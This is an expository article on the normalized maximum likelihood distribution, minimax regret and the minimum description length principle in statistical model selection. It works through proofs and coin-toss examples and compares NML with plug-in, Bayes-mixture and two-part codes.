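# Minimax regret and the normalized maximum likelihood distribution in model selection

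## What is the difficulty with unknown parameters when models are compared?

The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution is a single probability distribution that represents a whole statistical model whose parameters are unknown. It assigns each possible data set a probability proportional to the highest probability that any member of the model assigns it. NML is mainly used for model selection, the choice between competing explanations of the same data. This use is part of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the data the shortest description. Of all the distributions that could represent a model, NML has the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the number of extra bits needed to describe the data with the chosen distribution instead of with the member of the model that fits them best.

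Ten coin tosses show why a model needs a representative of this kind. Suppose the tosses give seven heads and three tails in a particular order. One explanation is that the coin is fair, which gives this sequence a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, about 0.00098. Another is that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads, its bias $\theta$. The probability of the sequence is then $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, which depends on the bias. It is about 0.0022 for a bias of 0.7, 0.00048 for 0.9 and 0.0000066 for 0.2. The sequence is more probable than under a fair coin only if the bias is between 0.5 and roughly 0.86. Because the second explanation does not give the data a definite probability, we cannot yet say which explanation makes the data more probable.

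A *model* is a set of probability distributions for the data, usually indexed by one or more parameters. (Information theorists often use "model" for a single distribution, as Grünwald warns statisticians in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.) The fair coin is a model with one member, while the coin of unknown bias, also called the Bernoulli model, has a member for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability that its distribution gives to the observed data, and the *maximum likelihood estimate* $\hat\theta$ is the value with the highest likelihood. With $n_1$ heads and $n_0$ tails in $n$ tosses, the logarithm of the likelihood is $n_1\log\theta + n_0\log(1-\theta)$. Its derivative is zero at $\hat\theta = n_1/n$, the observed frequency of heads, which is 0.7 for the ten tosses.

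One way to compare the models is to score the unknown-bias model by its best-fitting member, at 0.0022. The fair coin can never score higher under this rule, because the larger model also contains $\theta = 0.5$. The two models tie only when exactly half the tosses are heads, which happens about a quarter of the time when a fair coin is tossed ten times. Otherwise the rule selects the unknown bias, although the coin is fair. The problem is worse with richer models. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the probability of the next outcome depends on the $k$ outcomes before it, so a chain for coin tosses has $2^k$ parameters. Grünwald points out that if the order can go as high as $n-1$, some chain gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, whatever the sequence is. That chain overfits, meaning that it fits every accident in the data and is of no use for predicting more data.

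Maximized likelihoods are a poor basis for comparing models because they are not probabilities. For a single coin toss, the best-fitting bias is 1 if the result is heads and 0 if it is tails. Each result gets a probability of 1 under its own best-fitting bias, so the maximized likelihoods add up to 2. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) start from this problem to argue for representing each model by one distribution. The probabilities of all possible data sets must then add up to no more than 1, so a good fit to some data sets means a worse fit to others, and a model cannot be chosen merely because it contains a distribution that suits the data. They concede that this argument alone does not show that the requirement leads to good choices in practice. For that they rely on links to coding and prediction, agreement with established Bayesian methods, and statistical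 results about what happens as data accumulate.

### Probabilities as code lengths

The subject's unit of measurement comes from coding. A code assigns each possible outcome a string of binary digits, called a codeword. The receiver can split a message of several codewords without commas as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. For the letters a, b and c, Grünwald gives the code 0, 10, 11, which meets this condition, and the code 0, 10, 01, which does not. In the second code, 010 could mean "ab" or "ca".

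Short codewords are a scarce resource. A code of the first kind with codeword lengths $L(x)$ exists exactly when

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1,$$

a condition known as the Kraft inequality. For the code 0, 10, 11 the lengths are 1, 2 and 2, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Lengths of 1, 1 and 2 would give 1.25, and indeed no such code exists: once 0 and 1 are both codewords, any third codeword begins with one of them.

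The numbers $2^{-L(x)}$ therefore behave like probabilities, here 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Conversely, any distribution $P$ has a code whose length for each outcome is $-\log_2 P(x)$, rounded up to a whole number. When the outcome is a whole data set, rounding adds less than one bit, so researchers ignore it and allow fractional lengths. The *code length* of the data under a distribution is then minus the logarithm of their probability. For continuous data, the same formula applies with densities in place of probabilities, at a fixed precision of measurement. For the ten tosses, with logarithms to base 2, the code length is 10 bits under the fair coin, 17.2 bits under a bias of 0.2, and 8.8 bits under the best-fitting bias of 0.7.

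Anyone can use a code without believing that the corresponding distribution generated the data. The code 0, 10, 11 works on a text in which the three letters are equally frequent, taking 1.67 bits per letter on average, where the ideal for such a text is 1.58. If the data do come from $P$, the code that corresponds to $P$ is also guaranteed to have an expected length no longer than that of any other code. Jorma Rissanen, the IBM engineer who founded the MDL approach, built a philosophy of statistics on the idea that we can use a code without believing in its distribution. According to an obituary in the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter (2020), he held that we should regard probability models as languages for describing patterns in data and never as true.

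The sender and the receiver must agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could always choose a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword "1", and the short codeword would not be evidence of anything. A code fixed in advance rarely saves many bits on random data. By the Kraft inequality, at most $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ sequences of $n$ tosses, a fraction $2^{-k}$, can have codewords of $n-k$ bits or fewer. The probability that such a code shortens a fair coin's sequence by 20 bits or more is therefore less than one in a million. This is why a saving over the fair coin's 10 bits can count as evidence against the fair coin if the code was fixed in advance. The figure of 8.8 bits does not count as such a saving, because its code was chosen after looking at the tosses.

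### Code length as accumulated prediction error

The same number also measures how well a distribution predicts. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each toss before it happens and incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This is the *log loss*. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that a distribution $q$ gives to a sequence $x^n = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to each outcome in the light of the earlier ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

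$$\sum_{i=1}^n -\log q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) = -\log q(x^n).$$

The total log loss over successive predictions equals the code length of the whole sequence.

Grünwald and Roos discuss a forecasting rule that illustrates the identity. The rule sets the probability of heads to (heads so far + 1/2) / (tosses so far + 1). On the sequence heads, heads, tails, it gives the actual outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6. The losses are 1, 0.42 and 2.58 bits, which add up to 4 bits. The product of the probabilities is 1/16, which also has a code length of 4 bits. Every rule for forecasting outcomes one by one defines a distribution over whole sequences in this way, and every distribution over sequences defines a forecasting rule. Choosing the model whose representative gives the data the shortest code length therefore means choosing the one that would have predicted the data best, with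 each outcome predicted before it was seen.

MDL uses log loss rather than another measure of error, such as squared error, because the Kraft inequality ties log loss, and no other loss, to the length of a description. Grünwald and Roos mention two more reasons that do not depend on coding. Log loss is essentially the only measure that both rewards a forecaster for stating honest probabilities and depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Also, every forecasting rule corresponds to a betting strategy that earns more money the smaller the total log loss.

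### Regret

What remains is to say when one distribution represents a model well. It should give the data a high probability whenever some member of the model does. The *regret* of a distribution $q$ on the data $x^n$ measures how far it falls short of this:

$$\text{regret}(q, x^n) = -\log q(x^n) - \left[-\log p_{\hat\theta(x^n)}(x^n)\right].$$

The regret of $q$ is the code length of the data under $q$ minus their code length under the model's best-fitting member, which one can identify only after seeing the data. For heads, heads, tails, the best-fitting bias is 2/3. It gives the sequence a probability of 4/27 and a code length of 2.75 bits, so the regret of the forecasting rule above is 1.25 bits.

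No code can match the target in this definition, the code length of the best-fitting member, on every data set. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) explains that a receiver who does not know $\hat\theta$ in advance cannot tell which member's code to use for decoding. The paper keeps this target partly because anyone can compute it from the data alone. The shortfall could instead be measured against the distribution that generated the data, but nobody knows that distribution, and the model may not contain it.

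Regret depends on the data as well as on the distribution. If a fair coin stands in for the whole unknown-bias model, its regret on ten tosses is zero when five are heads and 1.2 bits when seven are, but 10 bits when all ten are, because a bias of 1 would have predicted that sequence with certainty. A distribution from outside the model can have negative regret on a few data sets, but it then has more regret on others. Comparing distributions therefore requires some way of combining their regrets over all possible data sets. One way is to use the largest regret, and NML is the distribution that minimizes it.

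### Four candidates

A distribution that has small regret relative to a model, whatever the data, is a *universal distribution* for that model. The word promises less than it seems to, since the universe in question is only the model. The literature offers several ways to construct one, and four of them matter most for the comparison with NML:

- Insert an estimate: predict each outcome with the parameter value estimated from the earlier outcomes, as in the three-toss example. The product of the predictions is the sequential plug-in distribution.
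- Average over a prior: give every parameter value a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of the probabilities. The result is a Bayes mixture.
- Describe the parameter first: encode a parameter value from a list, then encode the data with its help. If the list holds the nine biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the first part takes $\log_2 9$, or 3.2 bits, however many tosses follow.
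- Normalize the maximized likelihood: divide the maximized likelihood of the data by the total of the maximized likelihoods over all possible data sets. This is NML, and by its measure the fair coin is the better explanation of the ten tosses.

The third method came first. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed estimating both a model's structure and its parameters by minimizing the number of digits needed to write the data down. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had made a similar proposal in 1968, called minimum message length, though Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, stresses that their method is Bayesian, unlike Rissanen's. Rissanen added the plug-in construction in 1984 and the mixture in 1986. Meanwhile, Yuri Shtar'kov was working on data compression rather than model selection. In *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages* (1987), he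 looked for a code whose excess length stays below one common bound for every message from a source with unknown statistics, and the solution was NML. Rissanen connected this code with MDL and adopted it as the ideal nine years later, in *Fisher Information and Stochastic Complexity* (1996). Grünwald thinks the delay held back the theory's account of how complex a model is. More recently, Grünwald and Roos describe cases in which statisticians deliberately choose another universal distribution because they want better predictions of future data or firm limits on the rate of false positives, neither of which NML guarantees.

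## Why does the NML distribution have the smallest worst-case regret?

The minimax rule judges a distribution by its largest regret over all possible data sets. Imagine a statistician who has a model and knows that the data will be a sequence of $n$ outcomes. She announces a distribution $q$ over all sequences of that length. An opponent looks at $q$ and picks the sequence on which its regret is largest. The statistician wants the $q$ that keeps this largest regret as small as possible:

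$$\min_q \max_{x^n} \log\frac{m(x^n)}{q(x^n)}, \qquad \text{where } m(x^n) = \max_\theta p_\theta(x^n).$$

Here $m(x^n)$ is the maximized likelihood, the probability that the best-fitting member of the model gives to the data. The logarithm of the ratio is the regret, which is the difference between two code lengths. The smallest worst-case regret that the statistician can achieve is the *minimax regret*. She may choose any distribution over the sequences, whether or not it belongs to the model. Grünwald also lets her choose probabilities that total less than one, which correspond to codes that leave some codewords unused.

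The solution is the NML distribution, which divides each maximized likelihood by their total:

$$p_{\text{NML}}(x^n) = \frac{m(x^n)}{C_n}, \qquad C_n = \sum_{y^n} m(y^n).$$

The total $C_n$, called the *Shtarkov sum*, runs over every possible data set $y^n$. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The logarithm of $C_n$ is the *parametric complexity* of the model.

The Shtarkov sum is never less than 1, because the probabilities of any single member of the model total 1 and $m$ is at least as large as that member's probability on every sequence. A second, different member gives some sequence more probability than the first does, which raises the sum above 1. Only a model with a single distribution, such as the fair coin, has a Shtarkov sum of exactly 1 and a parametric complexity of zero.

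### The proof

The argument takes a few lines. Start with the regret of NML itself. On any data set that some member of the model allows,

$$\log\frac{m(x^n)}{p_{\text{NML}}(x^n)} = \log\frac{m(x^n)}{m(x^n)/C_n} = \log C_n.$$

The maximized likelihood cancels in the expression for the regret, so NML has the same regret on every data set, and the opponent cannot increase it by choosing a different data set.

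Now take any distribution $q$ that differs from NML. It must give at least one sequence $z^n$ less probability than NML does. If it gave every sequence at least as much, and some sequence more, its probabilities would total more than 1, because those of NML already total 1. On the sequence $z^n$,

$$\log\frac{m(z^n)}{q(z^n)} > \log\frac{m(z^n)}{p_{\text{NML}}(z^n)} = \log C_n.$$

The worst-case regret of $q$ is at least its regret on $z^n$, so it is greater than $\log C_n$. The minimax regret is therefore $\log C_n$, and only NML attains it.

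A second route shows how much worse the alternatives are. The regret of any $q$ splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{m(x^n)}{q(x^n)} = \log C_n + \log\frac{p_{\text{NML}}(x^n)}{q(x^n)}.$$

The first part of the regret, $\log C_n$, is the same for all distributions and all data. Rissanen and Roos, in *Conditional NML Universal Models*, use this fact to replace the maximized likelihood with NML in the minimax problem, which leaves a comparison between two proper distributions. The largest ratio between two such distributions is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when they are identical. Averaging the second part over all data sets, weighted by their NML probabilities, also gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $q$ from NML, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The average regret of $q$ is therefore $\log C_n$ plus this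 divergence, and its worst-case regret is at least that large.

The split also shows that $q$ has less regret than NML on exactly the data sets to which $q$ gives more probability than NML does. Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki make the same point in terms of codes in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*: shortening the code for one sequence means lengthening it for at least one other. So no distribution, including NML, is best for every data set.

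### Equal regret is not enough

The proof requires both that NML have the same regret on every sequence and that its probabilities total 1. Equal regret alone does not guarantee the smallest worst-case regret. For example, the two-part code that first names one of the nine biases from 0.1 to 0.9 has a regret of $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, on every sequence when measured against the nine-member model. For two tosses, however, the maximized likelihoods within this model are 0.81 for two heads, 0.81 for two tails and 0.25 for each mixed result. They total 2.12, so the minimax regret is only $\log_2 2.12$, or 1.08 bits.

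The two-part code corresponds to probabilities of $m(x^n)/9$, which total 0.24. The rest of its capacity goes to codewords that a sender never needs, such as those that name a bias of 0.1 and then describe two heads. Roos (2004), in *MDL Regression and Denoising*, warns against reading NML as a two-part code, with $\log C_n$ as the code length for the estimate and the remainder as the code length for the data. NML reserves no codewords for describing data with a parameter value other than the best-fitting one. It satisfies the Kraft inequality with equality, so no codeword can be shortened without lengthening another.

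In any model with $M$ members, the largest probability that a member assigns to a sequence is at most the sum of the probabilities that all members assign to it. Each member's probabilities sum to 1 over all sequences, so $C_n \le M$ and the minimax regret is at most $\log M$. It equals $\log M$ when no data set is possible under two different members.

Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, apply this result to programs that learn logical rules. In their running example, one of five students has cheated, and ten candidate rules say that cheating spreads from a particular student to a particular friend. A learner can switch these rules on in $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations, but these produce only ten different sets of cheats. Each set determines the answer to any question about who cheated. If the questions can tell all ten sets apart, ten data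 sets have a maximized likelihood of 1 and all others have 0. The minimax regret is then $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, compared with the 10 bits needed to name a combination of rules. Describing the same distribution in several ways does not increase the Shtarkov sum, which depends only on which distributions are in the model.

### When the sum is infinite

The proof divides by $C_n$, so this sum must be finite. It always is when there are finitely many possible data sets, because each maximized likelihood is at most 1. For $n$ coin tosses, the sum is at most $2^n$. With infinitely many possible data sets, the sum can be infinite, and then every distribution has infinite worst-case regret, as Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) note in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*. If some $q$ had a finite worst-case regret of $R$ bits, then $m(x^n)$ would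 be at most $2^R q(x^n)$ for every data set, and adding up both sides would give $C_n \le 2^R$, so the sum would be finite. The sum is infinite for many common models, including the normal distribution with an unknown mean, and the remedies need a separate discussion.

### Two tosses of a coin

Two tosses of a coin with unknown bias illustrate the theorem. If both tosses are heads (HH), the best-fitting bias is 1, and the maximized likelihood is 1. If both are tails (TT), the best-fitting bias is 0, and the maximized likelihood is again 1. For HT and TH, the best-fitting bias is 1/2, and each sequence has a maximized likelihood of 1/4. The Shtarkov sum is $1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.5$, and its logarithm is 1.32 bits.

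The table compares the regret, in bits, of NML with that of the fair coin and the add-half (Krichevsky–Trofimov) rule from the three-toss example. The add-half rule gives heads and tails each a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, then gives a repeat of that result a probability of 3/4 on the second toss.

| Tosses | Maximized likelihood | NML probability | NML regret | Fair-coin probability | Fair-coin regret | Add-half probability | Add-half regret |
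|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| HT | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| TH | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| TT | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | |

The fair coin has no regret on mixed results, because it is then the best-fitting member, but its regret is 2 bits when the tosses agree. The add-half rule is much closer to NML, with a worst-case regret only a tenth of a bit higher and a regret on mixed results a third of a bit lower. To lower its regret on HH and TT to 1.32 bits, the add-half rule would have to raise their probabilities from 0.375 to 0.4, and that probability could only come from the mixed results. Under NML, no such transfer lowers the maximum regret.

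No coin with a fixed bias produces the NML distribution over two tosses, which gives HH and TT probability 0.4 each. A coin that gives HH a probability of 0.4 needs a bias of about 0.63, and it would then give TT a probability of only 0.14. Under NML, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, but the second repeats it with probability 0.8, so the tosses are not independent. Requiring the model's representative to be one of its members would therefore have excluded the distribution with the smallest worst-case regret.

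The drawback of minimizing worst-case regret is easier to see with longer sequences. Rissanen and Roos compare several rules on strings of 30 binary outcomes, including Laplace's rule, which adds a whole count to each outcome where the add-half rule adds half a count. For 15 heads in 30 tosses, the regret of Laplace's rule is 2.16 bits, against 2.92 for NML. For 30 heads it is 4.95 bits, while NML stays at 2.92. Rissanen and Roos note that Laplace's rule has by far the smallest regret on most strings, but they think this matters little because the rule does badly on nearly constant strings, which are the ones a good code can shorten substantially.

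### The best guaranteed share of the fit

The theorem can do without codes. Grünwald and Roos define the *fitness ratio* of a distribution as $q(x^n)/m(x^n)$, the probability that it gives to the data as a share of what the best-fitting member gives. They look for the distribution whose smallest ratio is as large as possible:

$$\max_q \min_{x^n} \frac{q(x^n)}{m(x^n)}.$$

Since the regret is minus the logarithm of the ratio, this *maximin* problem has the same solution as the minimax problem. NML achieves a ratio of $1/C_n$ on every data set, and every other distribution has a lower ratio on at least one data set. For two tosses, NML's ratio is 0.4. The fair coin's ratio is 1 when the tosses differ and 0.25 when they agree, and the add-half rule's ratios are 0.5 and 0.375 in the same two cases.

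Grünwald and Roos use this version to justify NML to readers not interested in data compression. They argue that, since a representative distribution has to total 1, its fit should be proportional to the fit of the best member. This is a persuasive argument for proportionality, which treats all members alike, but a less persuasive one for using the worst case, which they present as one way to make the goal of a large ratio precise.

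The ratio can also be understood as a cost in betting. Barron, Roos and Watanabe mention gambling among the problems that normalized maximized likelihoods solve, and the two-toss example shows how. Suppose a bookmaker pays four dollars for each dollar staked on the correct pair of results. Someone who knew the best-fitting bias in advance, and divided one dollar among the pairs according to their probabilities under that bias, would end with $4 after HH or TT and $1 after a mixed pair. To guarantee the same payoffs without knowing the result, a gambler must stake $1 on HH, $1 on TT and 25 cents on each mixed pair, which costs $2.50. The Shtarkov sum, 2.5, is therefore the number of dollars needed to guarantee what one dollar would return with hindsight. A gambler with only one dollar can divide each stake by 2.5, which gives a bet in the NML proportions.

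### Data from a random source

So far the opponent has picked a data set. He could instead pick a probability distribution $g$, from which the data then come at random, and try to make the *average* regret large. In 2001 Rissanen proved that NML is also the solution to this problem:

$$\min_q \max_g \, E_g\!\left[\log\frac{m(X^n)}{q(X^n)}\right],$$

where $E_g$ is the average over data drawn from $g$, and $g$ may be virtually any distribution, inside the model or not. The value is again $\log C_n$, and Roos adds that every other choice of $q$ has a larger worst-case average.

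For a finite set of possible sequences, the result follows quickly from Shtar'kov's theorem. The expected regret under $g$ is an average of the regrets on individual sequences, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The opponent can reach that maximum by choosing a $g$ that produces the worst sequence with certainty. The worst-case expected regret therefore equals the worst-case regret for every $q$.

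The order of moves does not matter either. If the opponent has to announce $g$ before the statistician chooses, her best reply is $q = g$, because the code that corresponds to the source has the shortest expected length. The average regret is then $\log C_n$ minus the divergence of NML from $g$, and the opponent maximizes it by choosing $g$ equal to NML, which makes the divergence zero. For two tosses, the hardest source is one in which the second toss matches the first with probability $4/5$.

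Li (2023), in *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence*, takes Rissanen's result to mean that NML remains optimal even when the data come from outside the model. This is right if "optimal" refers to performance on the worst-case source. For a particular source $g$, the distribution $q = g$ has a shorter expected code length than NML, and a statistician who knew $g$ would use it. Regret in Rissanen's problem is also measured relative to the best member of the model, so if every member describes the source poorly, NML stays close to the best of these poor descriptions.

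### Regret and redundancy

Much of the literature on data compression measures the excess length of a code differently, by assuming that some member of the model, with parameter value $\theta$, generated the data. The *redundancy* of $q$ is then its expected code length minus that of the true distribution:

$$E_\theta\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(X^n)}{q(X^n)}\right].$$

Regret is defined for a single data set and compares $q$ with the distribution that fits that data set best. Redundancy compares $q$ with the distribution that produced the data, and averages over all the data sets that distribution could have produced. Usage varies between papers. Shtar'kov called the excess on a single message its redundancy, and some later authors call redundancy "expected regret".

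The redundancy under $\theta$ is never larger than the average regret under $\theta$, because the best-fitting member gives the data at least as much probability as the true one does. That average is never larger than the worst-case regret, so a bound on the worst-case regret also bounds the redundancy for every parameter value. For two tosses of a fair coin, NML has an average regret of 1.32 bits but a redundancy of only 0.32 bits. The 1-bit difference is the average amount by which the best-fitting bias outperforms the true one because it fits chance variation in the tosses.

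A distribution with the smallest worst-case redundancy can still have a large worst-case regret. For two tosses, the smallest worst-case redundancy is 1.09 bits, achieved by the distribution that gives a probability of 8/17 to each of HH and TT, and only 1/34 to each mixed result. NML has a higher maximum redundancy, 1.32 bits, which it reaches when the coin always lands the same way. But when the tosses are HT, the regret of the first distribution is 3.09 bits. Its average is guaranteed to be low only if a coin generated the data, because no coin produces a mixed pair more than half the time, while an opponent who picks the data directly can produce one every time.

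In their 1998 paper, Barron and colleagues also studied the average regret when the opponent may choose only sources inside the model. They showed that this restriction reduces the average regret the opponent can force by the smallest divergence between NML and any Bayes mixture, a weighted average of the model's members. For two tosses the reduction is zero, because weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the biases 0, 1/2 and 1 reproduce NML exactly. In some other models no mixture reproduces NML, so the restricted opponent forces strictly less regret than one who may choose any data set.

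### What the theorem assumes

The proof does not use a true distribution. The regret of NML is $\log C_n$ whether the data come from a coin, a person trying to imitate one, or a fixed mathematical rule. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, relies on this when comparing economic models of human choices, and treats probabilities as useful abstractions rather than as facts about how the choices were made. The theorem also does not require a prior, since the Shtarkov sum puts no weights on the parameter values. The NML distribution is the same whether a coin is described by its probability of heads or by its odds.

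However, the guarantee is relative to the model. Suppose 30 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The best-fitting bias is 1/2, which gives a code length of 30 bits, and NML gives 32.9. NML is within 2.92 bits of the best coin, as the theorem guarantees, but no coin of fixed bias can express the alternating pattern. To get a shorter code that uses this pattern, we have to add distributions that express it to the model, and enlarging the model never reduces its Shtarkov sum.

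The NML distribution also depends on which data sets were possible, because the Shtarkov sum includes results that never happened. If the experiment could not have recorded two tails, the sum for two tosses would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, and the NML probability of HT would rise from 0.1 to 1/6, even though the observed tosses and their likelihoods would be the same. In regression with normally distributed errors, Roos has to restrict the range of the data to make the sum finite, and the limits then affect the result.

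The statistician must also fix the number of outcomes $n$ in advance. Watanabe and colleagues call NML a *batch* strategy because it is the solution for sequences of one given length. The proof does not show that the same solution is optimal for shorter or longer sequences.

The theorem depends on log loss, under which regret is the logarithm of the ratio $m(x^n)/q(x^n)$. NML divides every maximized likelihood by the same number, so this ratio, and therefore the regret, is the same for every data set. Suppose the statistician instead wanted to minimize the largest *difference* between $m(x^n)$ and $q(x^n)$. For two tosses, she would give HH and TT a probability of 1/2 each and the mixed results a probability of zero. The largest difference would be 0.5, compared with 0.6 for NML, but if the tosses came up HT, her regret under log loss would be infinite. The theorem doesn't address whether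 the worst case over all data sets is the right thing to minimize.

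## Why not insert an estimate of the parameters?

NML requires a sum over every possible data set, which is often hard to compute and sometimes infinite. It is easier to get a single distribution from a model by estimating the parameters and using the distribution they specify. Some statisticians estimate the parameters from all the data, then score the model by the probability this distribution gives the same data. Others go through the data in order and predict each outcome using an estimate from the earlier outcomes only. Unlike the first method's scores, these predictions define a probability distribution, and their main weakness appears only when the model is wrong.

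### Estimating from the same data

If a model's parameters are estimated from the same data used to score it, its score is the maximized likelihood, $m(x^n)$. As the example of a single toss showed, these scores are not probabilities, because the parameter value changes with the data being scored. For ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the scores of all possible sequences sum to 4.66 instead of 1.

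These scores also favor large models. A smaller model can never outscore a larger one that contains it, just as the fair coin can never outscore the coin of unknown bias. De Rooij (2008) points out in *Minimum Description Length Model Selection* that this rule always selects the most complex model in regression with polynomials of unlimited degree. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ can pass through $n$ points exactly, even if the points are pure noise.

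A representative whose probabilities total 1 can't do well on so many data sets. Consider the 352 sequences of ten tosses that contain at least seven heads or at least seven tails. Their maximized likelihoods total 3.91. A single distribution could match the best-fitting coin on a few of them, but it could not give every one of them more than 1/3.91, or 26 percent, of its maximized likelihood, because its own total would then exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to any collection $A$ of data sets and any distribution $q$:

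$$\min_{x^n \in A} \frac{q(x^n)}{m(x^n)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sum_{x^n \in A} m(x^n)}.$$

When the distributions in a model together fit more data sets well, a single distribution can guarantee a smaller share of the maximized likelihood on every data set.

Grünwald and Roos consider the extreme case, a model so large that for every data set it contains a distribution giving that data set a probability of 1. For ten tosses, the maximized likelihood is then 1 on all 1024 sequences, so the model scores higher than the fair coin on every one. Its Shtarkov sum is 1024, so when the NML distribution alone represents the model, each sequence gets a probability of 1/1024, the same as under the fair coin. Bayesian statisticians use a similar argument to explain why averaging over a prior penalizes flexible models. Grünwald and Roos observe that the argument does not require the representative distribution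 to be an average.

### Estimating from earlier outcomes

The sequential plug-in distribution avoids the problem by never using an outcome to predict itself. If $\bar\theta(x^{i-1})$ is the estimate made from the first $i-1$ outcomes, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$p_{\text{plug-in}}(x^n) = \prod_{i=1}^n p_{\bar\theta(x^{i-1})}(x_i).$$

Like every rule that forecasts outcomes one by one, the plug-in rule assigns probabilities that sum to 1 over all sequences. Rissanen introduced it as a code in 1984, and the statistician Philip Dawid independently proposed it as a forecasting method the same year. The literature calls it *prequential*, short for "predictive sequential".

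The maximum likelihood estimate does not work here without modification. Suppose the first toss of a coin is heads. The observed frequency of heads is 1, so the raw estimate gives tails a probability of zero on the second toss. If tails comes up, its code length is infinite and the product of the predicted probabilities is zero. The model then cannot beat any other model, however well it predicts the remaining tosses. The raw estimate also gives no prediction for the first toss, because there are no earlier outcomes.

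The usual repair is to smooth the estimate by starting with imaginary outcomes. If $x_0$ is the value of an imaginary outcome and $n_0$ is the number of times it counts, the estimated mean after $i$ real outcomes is

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{n_0 x_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_i}{n_0 + i}.$$

For coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, adding one imaginary outcome of 1/2 to the data produces the add-half rule from the three-toss example. After one head, this rule gives tails a probability of 1/4. Adding two such outcomes produces Laplace's rule, which gives tails 1/3. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, describe another repair, which gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each until both have appeared and uses the raw frequencies from then on.

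For coin tosses, each of the two smoothed rules makes the same predictions as a Bayes mixture. This also holds for the extension of the Bernoulli model to more than two categories, but in other models the plug-in distribution and the mixture usually differ, and the plug-in code length can depend on the order of the data. For example, a plug-in code for normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean might estimate the mean as the average of the past outcomes and one imaginary outcome of 0. Apart from a constant, the code length of an outcome in nats is half its squared distance from the estimated mean. The total is then 2 nats for the data 0, 2 and 2.5 nats for the data 2, 0, where the first outcome moves the estimate to 1. A Bayes mixture gives both orders the same code length. According to Grünwald and de Rooij, Rissanen suggested using the order with the shortest code length when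 the data have no natural order.

The plug-in distribution is easy to compute. It does not require a sum over possible data sets, an average over parameter values or a horizon fixed in advance. Rissanen nevertheless regarded its code length as an approximation to the stochastic complexity, the code length under NML, rather than a rival definition, because the plug-in method needs ordered data and has what he called "a certain inherent singularity" at the start of the process.

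Researchers use sequential predictions for neural networks because they are easy to compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adopts them because NML would require the best-fitting network for every possible data set, which nobody can compute for deep networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also uses the sequential code length of the training data to measure how much information the trained network contains. Subtracting the code length of the data under the final network leaves the regret, which the paper proves is an upper bound on a description length for the network's parameters. Because it is only an upper bound, a large regret does not show that the network is complicated.

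### What happens when the model is wrong

For a long time there was no known theoretical reason to avoid the plug-in distribution. Many papers had shown that if a member of a model with $k$ parameters generated the data, its expected excess code length grows as $(k/2)\ln n$, the same rate as for NML and Bayes mixtures. De Rooij and Grünwald then used plug-in code lengths to choose between the Poisson and geometric models and got poor results, which De Rooij writes in his thesis "initially came as a complete surprise". They traced the problem to how the plug-in distribution behaves when no member of the model generated the data.

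Their result is about one-parameter exponential families. This class includes the Bernoulli, Poisson and geometric models, and the normal model with either its mean or its variance fixed. The members of such a family have probabilities or densities of the form

$$M_\eta(z) = \frac{h(z)\,e^{-\eta X(z)}}{Z(\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ is the parameter, $h$ is a fixed function and $Z(\eta)$ makes the total equal to 1. The estimate depends on the data only through the average of $X$, which in most of these examples is the outcome itself. The best-fitting member is the one under which the mean of $X$ equals that average.

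Suppose now that the outcomes are independent draws from some distribution $P$, which may lie outside the model. Let $M^*$ be the member closest to $P$, meaning the member with the shortest expected code length. The comparison is between the expected code length under the plug-in distribution and the expected code length under $M^*$. Grünwald and de Rooij proved that the difference, in nats, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{var}_P X}{\operatorname{var}_{M^*} X}\,\ln n + O(1),$$

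where $O(1)$ stands for a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. If $P$ belongs to the model, then $M^* = P$, the two variances are equal and the formula reduces to the familiar $\frac12 \ln n$. If $P$ lies outside the model, the ratio can take other values, while NML and Bayes mixtures keep the rate of $\frac12\ln n$ under mild conditions. The earlier papers had missed the effect because they assumed that the model was correct or studied models, such as the Bernoulli model, that contain every possible distribution of a single outcome.

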